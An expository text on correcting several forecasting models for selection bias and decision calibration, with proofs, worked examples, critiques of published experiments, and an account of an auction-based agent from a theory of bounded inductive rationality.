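Each month belongs to one group for A's weight and another for B's, so the groups overlap. As with multicalibration, correcting the forecasts in one group may make them worse in another. But each correction lowers the model's average squared error, so the process has to end. The proof also gives an upper limit on the number of corrections.

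Take a single forecast quantity, and let $\delta=E[y-h(x)\mid C]$ be the average amount by which the forecast is too low in group $C$. The algorithm adds $\delta$ to the forecast in this group. In any one case, the squared error falls by

$$(y-h(x))^2-(y-h(x)-\delta)^2=2\delta\,(y-h(x))-\delta^2.$$

The average of $y-h(x)$ in the group is $\delta$, so the average reduction there is $2\delta^2-\delta^2=\delta^2$. Nothing changes outside the group. The squared error over all cases therefore falls by exactly

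$$\Pr[C]\times\delta^2.$$

With several quantities, the total squared error is the sum of their squared errors, so $\delta^2$ becomes the sum of the squared shifts, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. When the algorithm corrected P in the half of the months when the fund followed it, P's squared error fell by $0.5\times(3.6^2+0.4^2)=6.56$.

The algorithm only makes a correction if $\Pr[C]$ times the largest average error is greater than $\alpha$. At least one component of $\delta$ is then larger than $\alpha/\Pr[C]$, so the squared error falls by more than

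$$\Pr[C]\times\left(\frac{\alpha}{\Pr[C]}\right)^2=\frac{\alpha^2}{\Pr[C]}\ge\alpha^2.$$

If all outcomes and initial forecasts are between 0 and $M$, each model's squared error starts at no more than $dM^2$ and can never fall below zero. The algorithm can therefore correct each model at most $dM^2/\alpha^2$ times, or $k\,dM^2/\alpha^2$ times in total across all $k$ models. If outcomes and forecasts can be as low as $-M$, the same argument gives a limit four times as high.

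The argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm chooses the groups, so it still holds when the groups change. Correcting one model may change which model has the highest self-assessed payoff, but it doesn't change the other models' squared errors. Each model's squared error never rises, and it falls by more than $\alpha^2$ every time the algorithm corrects that model.

*Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) describes this kind of correction as doing no harm, because applying it to an already trained model will only lower the model's squared error. But lower squared error doesn't guarantee that the model's recommendations will earn more.

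Roth's *Uncertain*, a draft textbook on estimating uncertainty, proves the same result for a single quantity between 0 and 1, but with a different tolerance. His algorithm stops when the group's share of cases times the square of its average error is at most $\alpha$ in every group, which takes at most $1/\alpha$ corrections. To limit the average error to 0.1 in a group with 10 percent of cases, the algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues needs $\alpha=0.01$ and up to 10,000 corrections, while Roth's needs $\alpha=0.001$ and at most 1,000. With these settings, Roth's algorithm allows an average error of 0.32 in a group with 1 percent of cases, where the Globus-Harris algorithm allows any error. In a group with half of all cases, Roth's allows 0.045 and the Globus-Harris algorithm allows only 0.02. Roth chose this tolerance because the error it allows grows at the same rate as the unavoidable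 sampling error when a group gets smaller.

Both proofs treat the average error in each group as known, but in practice the algorithm has to estimate it from past cases. Roth gives a bound for a single correction to a forecast of a quantity between 0 and 1. With 95 percent probability, the average error that remains is at most 0.027 if the correction uses 10,000 cases, and at most 0.27 if it uses 100. Correcting the forecast for a rare group therefore takes a large dataset. The algorithm also chooses later groups based on earlier corrections that used the same data, so it may start to correct for chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one record can influence the results.

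### The first round with two models

The earlier example of two models with a common payoff shows why the algorithm must choose again which model to follow after each round of corrections. In the portfolio example's terms, there is only one asset, and both models always recommend putting all the money in it. As before, each model forecasts 0.8 after a high signal and 0.2 after a low one. If a coin toss breaks a tie, the result for each case stays the same in later rounds.

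Each model wins in half of all cases, and in those cases its forecast is 0.096 too high on average. Suppose the system corrects each model only where it won, which is all the condition requires. It subtracts 0.096 from the winning forecast in every case and leaves the losing forecast unchanged.

| Signals | Share of cases | Winner's forecast, corrected | Loser's forecast | Forecast the system now follows |
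|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0.34 | 0.704 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One high, one low | 0.32 | 0.704 | 0.2 | 0.704 |
| Both low | 0.34 | 0.104 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the signals disagree, the model with the high signal still has the higher forecast. But when they agree, the two forecasts were equal before the correction, so the model that lost the coin toss now has the higher one. The system switches to this model, whose forecast hasn't been lowered. The forecast that it follows averages

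$$0.34\times 0.8+0.32\times 0.704+0.34\times 0.2=0.565,$$

so the selection bias has fallen from 0.096 to about 0.065 instead of zero. The correction was exactly right for the old winners, but in 68 percent of cases they are no longer the winners.

The next round subtracts 0.065 from each new winner. When both signals are high, the winning forecast falls from 0.8 to 0.735, which is still above the other model's 0.704. When both are low, it falls from 0.2 to 0.135, which is still above 0.104. When the signals disagree, it falls from 0.704 to 0.639. The correction no longer changes the winner in any case, so the selection bias is zero.

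The system could have avoided the second round by continuing to follow the original winners. Their corrected forecasts average 0.5, which is the average payoff. But it would then often follow a model that no longer had the highest self-assessed payoff, which would be hard to justify in a problem where the models recommended different actions.

### The full correction on the same example

Globus-Harris and colleagues also correct each model where the other one wins. In the example, the losing forecast averages 0.404 and the payoff averages 0.5, so the first round adds 0.096 to the loser's forecast as well as subtracting 0.096 from the winner's. The table shows what happens if the system repeats both corrections and recomputes the winners each time.

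| Rounds completed | Forecast followed, both signals high | Forecast followed, signals disagree | Forecast followed, both low | Selection bias | Squared error of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.096 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.704 | 0.296 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.573 | 0.235 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 0.812 | 0.526 | 0.212 | 0.017 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 0.804 | 0.510 | 0.204 | 0.006 | 0.131 |

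The first round makes the selection bias worse. When the signals agree, the model that lost the coin toss now has a forecast 0.096 higher than before, and the system switches to it. The squared error still falls, as the proof requires. But the proof does not establish that the selection bias falls in every round, so stopping the algorithm early could leave a larger bias than at the start.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm corrects each model six times, far below the proof's upper limit of 10,000. It stops after three rounds because each group contains half of the cases, which makes an average error of 0.017 acceptable.

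If the rounds continued, both models' forecasts would approach the correct value of 0.5 when the signals disagree and return to 0.8 or 0.2 when they agree. Each model can learn that the signals disagree because its corrections depend on which model won, which carries some information about the other model's signal. The forecasts still aren't calibrated, because when the signals agree they have the same offsetting errors as before.

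The additional corrections are useful if the system can also choose a sure alternative worth 0.75. When each model was corrected only where it won, the highest forecast the system followed was 0.735, so it would always take the alternative. After the full correction, it follows the models when both signals are high and takes the alternative otherwise. It earns 0.815 on average, as much as a system that sees both signals. Oil companies that correct their own estimates before bidding can't achieve this in the corresponding example, because they don't yet know which rival has the highest estimate.

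The result doesn't depend on the coin toss. Globus-Harris and colleagues count a tie as a win for both models, so the two groups overlap whenever the signals agree. Roth shows that the order of the corrections doesn't matter as long as the groups stay fixed. Each group adds its own total to the original forecast, and one least-squares calculation can find all the totals. Here, the calculation subtracts 0.3 from a model's forecast where that model has the highest forecast and adds 0.3 where the other model does. In a tie, the two corrections cancel and the forecasts stay at 0.8 or 0.2. When the signals disagree, both forecasts become 0.5. The repeated rounds approach these same forecasts, but this calculation reaches them in one step.

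The two models in the example end up agreeing, although the algorithm isn't designed to make them agree. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, make agreement an explicit goal. They consider two equally accurate models, which can often recommend different actions even if their forecasts are nearly the same. If one model forecasts 5.1 percent for A and 5.0 for B, and the other forecasts the reverse, the fund will put 60 percent of its money in a different asset depending on which model it uses. Du and colleagues first reconcile the forecasts, then calibrate both models for the decision at hand. In their experiments, the resulting models led to better decisions and recommended the same action almost everywhere. But Globus-Harris and colleagues note that the bounds for this method grow with the number of possible actions, which makes them much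 less useful for a fund with billions of possible portfolios.

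## What the correction guarantees, what it costs and what the experiments showed

When the algorithm stops, each model's forecasts are nearly right on average in every group. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove three results about a system that then follows the model with the highest self-assessed payoff after correction.

### The three results

Suppose there are $k$ models, each forecasting $d$ quantities, and every outcome has magnitude at most $M$. As before, $\alpha$ is the tolerance, $h_i(x)$ is model $i$'s list of forecasts (now corrected), $\pi_i(x)$ is the action it recommends, and $y$ is the list of outcomes. Let $i^*$ be the model the system follows in a given case.

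The selection bias is now close to zero:

$$\big|E[\pi_{i^*}(x)\cdot h_{i^*}(x)]-E[\pi_{i^*}(x)\cdot y]\big|\le 2d\sqrt{\alpha kM}.$$

The system also earns nearly the average of the highest self-assessed payoff in each case:

$$E[\pi_{i^*}(x)\cdot y]\ge E\big[\max_i \pi_i(x)\cdot h_i(x)\big]-2d\sqrt{\alpha kM}.$$

This follows from the bound on the bias, because the system always follows the model with the highest self-assessed payoff. It matters because the average of the highest report can be well above the highest average report. In the earlier example of two unrelated actions, the two averages were 0.65 and 0.5. But the bound uses the corrected reports, and the correction may remove the apparent gain. In the example with a common payoff, the highest report averages 0.596 before the correction and 0.5 after it, which is what either model earns alone.

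The remaining result resembles a bound on swap regret, with models in place of actions. Let $\phi$ be any rule that replaces each model with another, such as "whenever the system would follow model 1, follow model 3 instead". Then

$$E[\pi_{i^*}(x)\cdot y]\ge E[\pi_{\phi(i^*)}(x)\cdot y]-4d\sqrt{\alpha kM}.$$

This holds because the payoff of the model that the system follows is close to that model's self-assessed payoff. That self-assessed payoff is at least as high as the replacement's, which is close to what the replacement would earn. The last step is why the algorithm also corrects each model where the system follows a different one. The result doesn't rule out gains from a more selective rule, such as replacing model 1 with model 3 only in winter.

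### The error term and the number of rounds

The error term has two parts. The algorithm sorts each asset's weight into ranges of width $w$, which gives $kd/w$ groups in which a model's errors affect the followed payoff. Each group contributes an error of at most $\alpha$, so together they contribute at most $\alpha kd/w$. Weights also vary within a range, which adds at most $dwM$. Narrower ranges reduce the second part but increase the first. The two parts are equal when $w=\sqrt{\alpha k/M}$, which makes their sum $2d\sqrt{\alpha kM}$.

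Suppose there are four models and four quantities, outcomes are between 0 and 1, and the user wants an error of at most 0.1. The tolerance then has to be about 0.000039, and each range of weights is 0.0125 wide. The limit on the number of rounds is

$$\frac{k\,dM^2}{\alpha^2}=\frac{4\times4\times1}{0.000039^2}\approx 10\text{ billion}.$$

If the user accepts an error of $\varepsilon$, the limit is $16\,d^5k^3M^4/\varepsilon^4$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the limit by 16, doubling the number of models multiplies it by 8, and doubling the number of quantities multiplies it by 32.

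The longest run in the experiments by Globus-Harris and colleagues lasted roughly 8,000 rounds. They don't report the tolerance, so we can't compare this directly with the limit, but we have good reason to expect far fewer rounds than the limit. The limit allows for corrections that lower the squared error by only $\alpha^2$, which would require a group containing every case. A correction to a group with 1 in 320 of the cases lowers the error by at least 320 times as much.

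The guarantee is also weaker for models that the system rarely follows. With the same settings, the bound on the average error is 0.1 for a model followed in a quarter of cases, but about 1.3 for one followed in 1 percent of cases. If the weights add up to one, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1.3 guarantees nothing.

### A corrected model can earn less than the original

All three results compare the system with the corrected models. They don't show whether the system will earn more than the original models did. A correction can even make a model's recommendations worse.

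In the skipper's problem, for example, a day in port is worth 0.7. With only one model, the algorithm checks the days the skipper sails and the days the skipper stays in port.

| Share of days | Actual chance of calm | Original forecast | Original action | Corrected forecast | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Sail | 0.75 | Sail |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Sail | 0.683 | Stay in port |
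| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Stay in port | 0.233 | Stay in port |

On sailing days, the original forecasts average 0.85, but the sea is calm only 75 percent of the time. The algorithm subtracts 0.1 from both forecasts used on those days, lowering 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.75 to 0.65. The skipper stops sailing on days when the forecast is now 0.65. In the next round, the algorithm lowers the forecast on the remaining sailing days from 0.85 to 0.75 and adds 0.033 to the forecasts on port days. The forecasts are now right on average for both groups of days, so the algorithm stops.

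Before the correction, the skipper expected 0.775 but earned 0.725. After it, the skipper both expects and earns 0.7125. The self-assessment is now accurate, but the skipper earns less because the new forecasts lead the skipper to stay in port on a quarter of days when sailing would pay more.

Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may not raise what the models' policies earn. The abstract of their published version is easy to misread on this point because it says both of the paper's methods can provably improve on all the initial policies.

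The method also has practical drawbacks. The user needs every model's forecasts, which a supplier of recommendations may not reveal or may never have made. The user must also keep all $k$ models up to date and solve the optimization problem for each in every case. The guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as past ones. The techniques of Noarov and colleagues could relax this assumption if outcomes arrive soon after the forecasts, but Globus-Harris and colleagues consider such a version mainly of theoretical interest.

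### A method that needs only the recommendations

The same paper describes a method that needs less computation and uses the models' recommendations but not their forecasts. It uses a single forecaster, which can start by predicting the average outcome in every case. The algorithm groups cases by the weight each asset receives from the forecaster's own policy and, separately, from each of the $k$ given policies. It then corrects the forecaster until its forecasts are nearly right in every group. With four assets, four models and 80 ranges of weights, there are 1,600 groups to check, compared with 5,120 for the full method.

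This method does give a guarantee relative to the original policies. If $h$ is the corrected forecaster and $\pi_h$ is its policy, then for every original policy $\pi_i$,

$$E[\pi_h(x)\cdot y]\ge E[\pi_i(x)\cdot y]-4d\sqrt{\alpha M}.$$

The forecaster can accurately estimate the average payoff of each original policy, because it is right on average in the groups that policy defines. It can do the same for its own policy. Since its own policy has the highest forecast payoff in every case, none of the original policies can earn much more than its own.

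In the skipper's example, the forecaster starts with the overall chance of calm, 0.475. The original policy recommends sailing on half of all days, and the sea is calm on 75 percent of those days and 20 percent of the others. The forecaster therefore learns to predict 0.75 and 0.20. The skipper sails whenever the original policy recommends it and earns 0.725 again.

The drawback is that recommendations can contain much less information than forecasts. In the earlier example with two unrelated actions, if each model always recommends its own action, the recommendations never change. The forecaster can then learn only that each action yields 0.5 on average, and its policy also yields 0.5. A system that sees the models' forecasts and takes the action with the higher forecast yields 0.65.

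Globus-Harris and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, with this method, the forecaster's policy does at least as well as each original policy even within a single group, such as the days when the original policy recommends sailing. Their conditions don't guarantee this, as the following counterexample shows. Each row covers a quarter of all days, and staying in port again yields 0.7.

| Original policy | Forecaster's policy | Forecast chance of calm | Actual chance of calm |
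|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | Sail | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Sail | Stay in port | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Stay in port | Sail | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Stay in port | Stay in port | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The forecasts are right on average in all four groups: the days when the original policy recommends sailing, the days when it recommends port, and the same two groups for the forecaster's policy. Over all days, the forecaster's policy earns 0.775 and the original earns 0.725, as the overall guarantee requires. But the forecaster's policy earns less than the original on the days when the original recommends sailing, 0.70 compared with 0.75.

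The proof assumes that accuracy in each group implies accuracy where two groups overlap, which doesn't follow. Checking the overlaps separately would repair the claim, but it would require many more groups. The overall guarantee doesn't depend on this step.

### Four experiments on synthetic data

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested both methods on synthetic data. Each case had 20 features, one of which was a category chosen at random from five. The models forecast four outcomes, which were linear functions of the features plus noise.

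The initial models were sets of decision trees trained on 10,000 cases, and each model had a different specialty. Two experiments used four models, each of which could forecast one of the outcomes. The other two used five models, each of which could forecast all four outcomes but only for one category. Outside its specialty, a model predicted the average.

The experiments also used two sets of rules for the weights. One was the variance limit from the portfolio problem. The other allowed each weight to range from 0 to 1 but limited the sum of the first two to 0.5 and the sum of the second and third to 0.6.

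| Experiment | Initial models | Rules for the weights | Payoff of the full method | Payoff of the policies-only method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One for each outcome | Variance limit | Optimal | Slightly above the best initial model |
| B | One for each category | Variance limit | Optimal | Above the best initial model |
| C | One for each outcome | Limits on sums | Optimal | Above the best initial model |
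| D | One for each category | Limits on sums | Nearly optimal | Above the best initial model |

For both methods, the self-assessed payoff converged to the realized payoff. The full method took much longer because it required solving many more optimization problems. Experiment A took 83 minutes with the full method and 3.8 minutes with the policies-only method. The long running time is also why the researchers used only 400 cases for the corrections.

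The optimal payoffs are suspicious because "optimal" here means the payoff of someone who already knows the outcomes. A model that sees only the features can't predict the noise, so it should earn less on new cases unless the noise is too small to affect the best choice.

The likely explanation is that the researchers measured payoffs on the same 400 cases they used for the corrections. The paper doesn't mention separate test data, and the caption of one figure refers to "each training datapoint". The 400 cases have only 1,600 outcomes, and each correction can adjust the forecasts of all four outcomes in a group. After several thousand corrections, the models could have largely memorized the outcomes, including their noise.

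A strict tolerance makes memorization more likely. The settings that give an error of 0.1 in the earlier calculation create 320 groups for each asset, with little more than one case per group. If a group contains a single case, the algorithm must adjust the forecast to within 0.016 of that case's outcome.

If the payoffs do come from the 400 cases, the experiments show that the algorithm works as designed but not how well it would do on new cases. The match between self-assessed and realized payoffs would then follow from the proof, which applies to any dataset the algorithm treats as the whole population. The full method's advantage over the policies-only method could also come partly from fitting the noise more closely.

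By the end, the corrected models also recommended nearly the same actions in each case, so it hardly mattered which one the system followed. In experiments A and B, it followed all of them about equally often, while in C and D it mostly followed the first. The models' agreement could mean that they had learned from one another's selection events, as in the example with a common payoff, or that they had memorized the same 400 cases.

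### Reconciling two models without making decisions worse

Du and colleagues build on an earlier procedure by Roth and others, which reconciles two models' forecasts without considering the decisions that depend on them. Their method also makes the two models agree, but it limits how much worse either model's decisions can become. They tested their corrections on separate data.

An example based on one of their proofs shows why this can go wrong. A hospital treats patients whose forecast probability of illness is above 0.5. Half of its patients are of a type that is never ill, and the other half are of a type that always is. The first model forecasts 0.4 for the healthy type and 0.2 for the ill type, and the second forecasts 0.6 and 0.4. The second model's average forecast of 0.5 is right, so the earlier procedure adds 0.2 to both of the first model's forecasts. This reduces the first model's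 average squared error from 0.40 to 0.36. But under its original forecasts the hospital would correctly leave healthy patients untreated, whereas under the new ones it would treat them and still not treat the ill patients.

Du and colleagues therefore take a pair of actions and look for cases in which one model recommends the first, the other recommends the second, and at least one predicts a clear benefit from its choice. The models can't both be right about which action is better on average in these cases. The algorithm corrects the forecasts of the model that is further from the truth about the difference between the two actions, then calibrates that model for the decision within the same group of cases.

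The second step protects the model's payoff. After this step, the forecasts give an accurate comparison between the model's new recommendations and the one action it used to recommend throughout the group. On the skipper's original sailing days, this step would raise the forecast from 0.65 back to 0.75, and the skipper would continue to sail.

If the algorithm corrects a model $T$ times, the model's average loss increases by at most $T\beta\sqrt d\,K$, where $K$ is the number of actions and $\beta$ is the tolerance for the calibration step. The limit on $T$ doesn't depend on $\beta$, so a user can make the possible increase as small as they like by choosing a small enough $\beta$. The full method of Globus-Harris and colleagues doesn't give the original models this protection.

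In one experiment, Du and colleagues used 40,000 ImageNet photographs to correct the forecasts of two standard image classifiers and 10,000 to test them. The decision-maker chose among ten actions with randomly generated losses. In another experiment, they trained two networks to recognize seven skin diseases and used the forecasts to decide whether to treat each patient. They set aside a fifth of the images for correction and another fifth for testing.

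On the test images in both experiments, the new method led to better decisions than reconciling the forecasts alone, even though it reduced the squared error less. On ImageNet, reconciling the forecasts alone sometimes made decisions worse. Decision calibration helped by itself, and applying the new method afterwards helped further.

This is better evidence that such corrections carry over to new cases, at least when there are few actions and plenty of data. But the system in these experiments never chose between the models by their self-assessed payoffs, so the results don't show how much selection bias would remain.

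### Later methods and the amount of data they need

*Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (Colini Baldeschi, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2025) develops a method very similar to the policies-only one. The paper mainly addresses matching, in which a system pairs people or items to maximize the total value of the pairs. The system has one forecaster, but its developers may suspect that another rule would use the forecasts better than choosing the pairs with the highest total forecast value.

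The algorithm corrects the forecaster until its forecasts are right on average for the pairs that each rival rule would choose and for the pairs that look best under the corrected forecasts. Choosing the pair with the highest total is then at least as good as the best rival rule, apart from a small error. The argument is the same as for the policies-only method.

The correction needs a lot of data. The simplest version needs a number of cases proportional to $n^5/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of people or items and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Estimating the payoff of each rival rule and using the best one would take only about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ cases. Colini Baldeschi and colleagues argue that the correction is still worthwhile because it also makes the forecasts more accurate and lets developers keep one standard decision rule instead of adding exceptions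 to it.

The experiments used synthetic data and a linear forecaster for outcomes that weren't linear. Each check for errors used new cases, to avoid correcting the same noise repeatedly, and the final payoffs were estimated from 4,000 samples. When the algorithm converged, the corrected forecaster generally did better than the best rival rule. With ten items to match, this took about 260,000 cases at a loose tolerance and about a million at half that tolerance. Both numbers are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the theory requires, but far larger than the 400 cases in the 2024 experiments. When the checks used too few cases, noise could trigger unnecessary corrections.

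*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) presents a method that trains a new model in each round, with the previous model's forecast as an additional input, and divides the forecasts into ranges only once, at the end. Each range needs enough cases for its correction to hold up on new data, and when forecasts are divided in every round, a poor choice of width may do more damage as the rounds continue. The method doesn't necessarily need less data, because its models have to be more flexible. It also forecasts only one quantity, so it would need extending before it could replace the correction for portfolios.

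They also ask whether holding back data for corrections is worthwhile. They cite experiments by Hansen and others in which models calibrated by simpler methods were, on some benchmarks, more accurate across groups than models trained on less data because some was set aside for a separate correction. A user with limited data should therefore compare the corrected system on new cases with models trained on all the data.

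Other recent work handles disagreement between models differently. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, reconcile pairs of models that disagree near the case being forecast, and report that this reduces disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) combines forecasters by having them exchange predictions until they agree. One version handles decisions that depend on many quantities, but the communication it needs still grows with the number of actions.

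*LEC* (2025) limits errors among the answers that a system accepts, without changing the forecasts. The system sends each question to at most one model and accepts the answer only if that model's uncertainty is below a threshold. *LEC* uses past cases to set the thresholds so that the system accepts as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen level. If no thresholds can achieve this, the system gives no answers.

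## Agents that hold hypotheses to their promised rewards

Globus-Harris and colleagues' correction shifts forecasts to fit past cases with known outcomes. An agent that starts without such data can instead let its models promise rewards, and trust each model only to the extent that its earlier promises proved accurate. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies such agents.

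The agent faces a long sequence of decisions. In each round it sees a finite set of options, picks one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns the rewards the other options would have given. The options can change from round to round, and the agent tries only to do well in the current round.

A hypothesis is a program that, in each round, recommends an option and outputs a promise, which is its own assessment of the reward the agent should expect from that option. The agent also states its own estimate of the reward it is about to receive. The list of hypotheses can be infinite and might include every program that runs within some time limit.

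The theory is meant for agents with limited computing power. Suppose one option pays the value of the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and another pays 0.6 for certain. Bayesian decision theory assumes that agents know every relevant mathematical fact, so it can only recommend computing the digit and choosing accordingly. That computation is probably infeasible. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible, and Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that explains why.

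### Two criteria

Under the no-overestimation criterion, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If $e_t$ is the estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward, then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le\varepsilon$$

must hold for every positive $\varepsilon$, however small, once $T$ is large enough.

This criterion doesn't constrain the agent's choices. An agent that always takes the worst option and correctly expects little from it meets the criterion.

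The coverage criterion makes the agent look for better options. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more reward than the agent itself estimates. It can do this finitely many times without justification. To reject the hypothesis infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by taking the recommended option in some rounds and comparing the reward with the promise. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over these tests. The record's value in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis must fall without limit.

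The tests are necessary because an agent that always takes the best-looking option corrects only forecasts that are too high. If a forecast is too low, the agent doesn't take the option and never learns that the forecast was wrong. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that chooses between \$5 and \$10 and gets its beliefs from a betting market. A wealthy trader bets that taking the \$10 would turn out badly. The agent then takes the \$5, which cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in every later round. An agent can prevent this by occasionally choosing at random, but a random choice may be disastrous, and its results may differ from those of the same choice made deliberately.

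A simpler theory without promises, in which the agent follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most in its tests, fails if the agent tests different hypotheses in different kinds of rounds. Suppose half of all rounds offer a choice between rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, and the other half offer a choice between 0.6 and 0.9. One hypothesis always takes the larger reward. Another takes the smallest reward above 0.5, or the larger reward if neither is above 0.5. If the agent tests the first hypothesis only in the low-reward rounds and the second only in the high-reward rounds, they earn 0.4 and 0.6 on average. The second looks better, although over all rounds it would average 0.5 and the first would average 0.65.

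Promises solve this problem because the agent compares the reward it gets from each hypothesis with what that hypothesis promised for the same rounds. If the hypothesis that takes the larger number promises 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones, its promises hold whichever rounds the agent tests it in, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

### Betting on digits of π

In round $t$, the agent can either take a sure amount $x_t$ or bet on the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. These digits seem to behave like coin tosses for anyone who can't compute them in time, though nobody has proved this.

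One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly $x_t$. Its record stays at zero in any set of tests, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore at least $x_t$ from some round on, but an agent that never bets can still satisfy this condition.

Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. An agent that kept rejecting this hypothesis would have to keep testing it. The agent can't predict the digits, so about half of the tests would give a reward of 1, and the record would rise by 0.01 per test on average instead of falling. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

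In the long run, the estimate is then at least the larger of 0.5 and $x_t$, apart from a vanishing error. Because the agent mustn't overestimate, it has to earn that much on average. It can do this only by betting when the sure amount is below 0.5 and taking the sure amount when it is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the sure amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this earns 0.625 on average, while always betting or never betting earns 0.5.

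The argument works only if the promises stay slightly below 0.5. A hypothesis that promised exactly 0.5 would earn what it promised on average, but runs of bad luck would sometimes push its record very low. The agent could reject it in just those rounds and still meet the coverage criterion.

The argument also assumes that the agent's choice of when to test isn't correlated with the digits. The paper's definition of randomness ensures this by requiring that no selection rule within the agent's computing power can pick out digits whose average differs from 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is then right given everything that choice depends on, which is the condition for a chosen forecast to be accurate.

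Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for other options. If the agent can quickly identify an option whose reward in each round is at least some known amount, its long-run average reward will be at least that amount. The proof again uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises the known amount, so the reward is never less than promised.

### The auction

To show that an agent can meet both criteria, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one. It keeps an account for each hypothesis, with a balance that starts at zero, and holds a sealed-bid auction in every round:

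1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or its whole balance if the promise is larger than that.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, whether it won or not.

Unlike an oil company, a hypothesis has no reason to bid low, because it is a fixed program and its balance is only a score.

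Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to an unlimited amount over time, so that it can always recover from its losses. But the total allowance across all hypotheses, averaged over rounds, must approach zero. The agent can meet both conditions by giving the $i$-th hypothesis on the list $1/(n\,i^2)$ after round $n$.

Suppose the first hypothesis recommends an option that always gives a reward of 0.5, and promises 0.5. The second recommends an option that always gives 0.3, but promises 0.9. In round 1 both balances are zero, so the bids tie, and we can let the first hypothesis win. From round 2 on, its balance is large enough for it to bid 0.5.

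The second hypothesis collects 0.52 in allowances over the first four rounds. In round 5 it bids all of this, wins, and receives 0.3. Its next allowance brings it to 0.35, so it has to save more before it can win again. It then wins in rounds 11, 24, 53, 118, 263 and 585. It loses about 0.2 with each win, and the allowances keep shrinking, so the gap between wins more than doubles each time. The agent never stops testing the option, though, so it would eventually find out if its reward rose to 0.9.

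If the second option had paid 0.6 from the start, the second hypothesis would have won every round from the fifth on. After each win it would have 0.6 plus its latest allowance, so its bids would soon be barely above 0.6. The agent would follow the hypothesis's advice without believing its promise of 0.9, and the agent's own estimates would be nearly right.

The auction meets the coverage criterion because the agent rejects a hypothesis only if the hypothesis's balance is too small to bid its full promise. Promises are at most 1, so the balance must then be less than 1. The hypothesis must therefore have lost all but less than 1 of its total allowances in the rounds it won, which are its tests. Since the allowances add up without limit, the losses must too. The agent also can't stop testing a hypothesis that keeps promising more, because the hypothesis's balance would grow until it could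 bid its full promise and win.

This agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses on its list. That is unavoidable if the list contains every program that runs within a time limit and the agent often must choose between options while estimating its reward at less than 1. If the agent itself ran within that limit, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

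### Why total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance

Money enters the accounts through allowances and rewards and leaves only through winning bids. The winning bid is also the agent's estimate. After $T$ rounds, the balances therefore add up to

$$\text{total allowance}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t).$$

No hypothesis can bid more than it has and rewards are never negative, so no balance ever falls below zero. The sum can't be negative either, which gives

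$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\;\le\;\sum_{n=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n\,i^2}\;=\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T\right).$$

After 1,000 rounds, the right-hand side is $1.645\times7.485=12.3$, so the agent has overestimated by at most about 0.012 per round. This bound is 0.48 after 10 rounds, 0.085 after 100 and 0.000024 after a million, and it approaches zero, as the no-overestimation criterion requires.

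In the earlier example of two models with a common payoff, the selection bias was 0.096. If the two models bid in this auction instead, their total allowance over 1,000 rounds is $1.25\times7.485=9.4$, so the average estimate can exceed the average payoff by at most 0.0094. A model that wins too often on exaggerated reports loses money and soon can't afford to bid them.

The bound holds for every sequence of rewards, even if an opponent who knows the agent's program chooses the rewards. Unlike the forecaster of Noarov and colleagues, the agent doesn't need to randomize, because it forecasts only the reward of the option it takes and its estimates are allowed to be too low.

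### The bound for a single hypothesis

The same argument works for each account separately. Hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ after round $n$, and its balance never falls below zero. If it wins $N_i$ of the first $T$ rounds, then

$$\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{t\,:\,i\text{ wins}}(e_t-r_t)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N_i\,i^2}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T\right).$$

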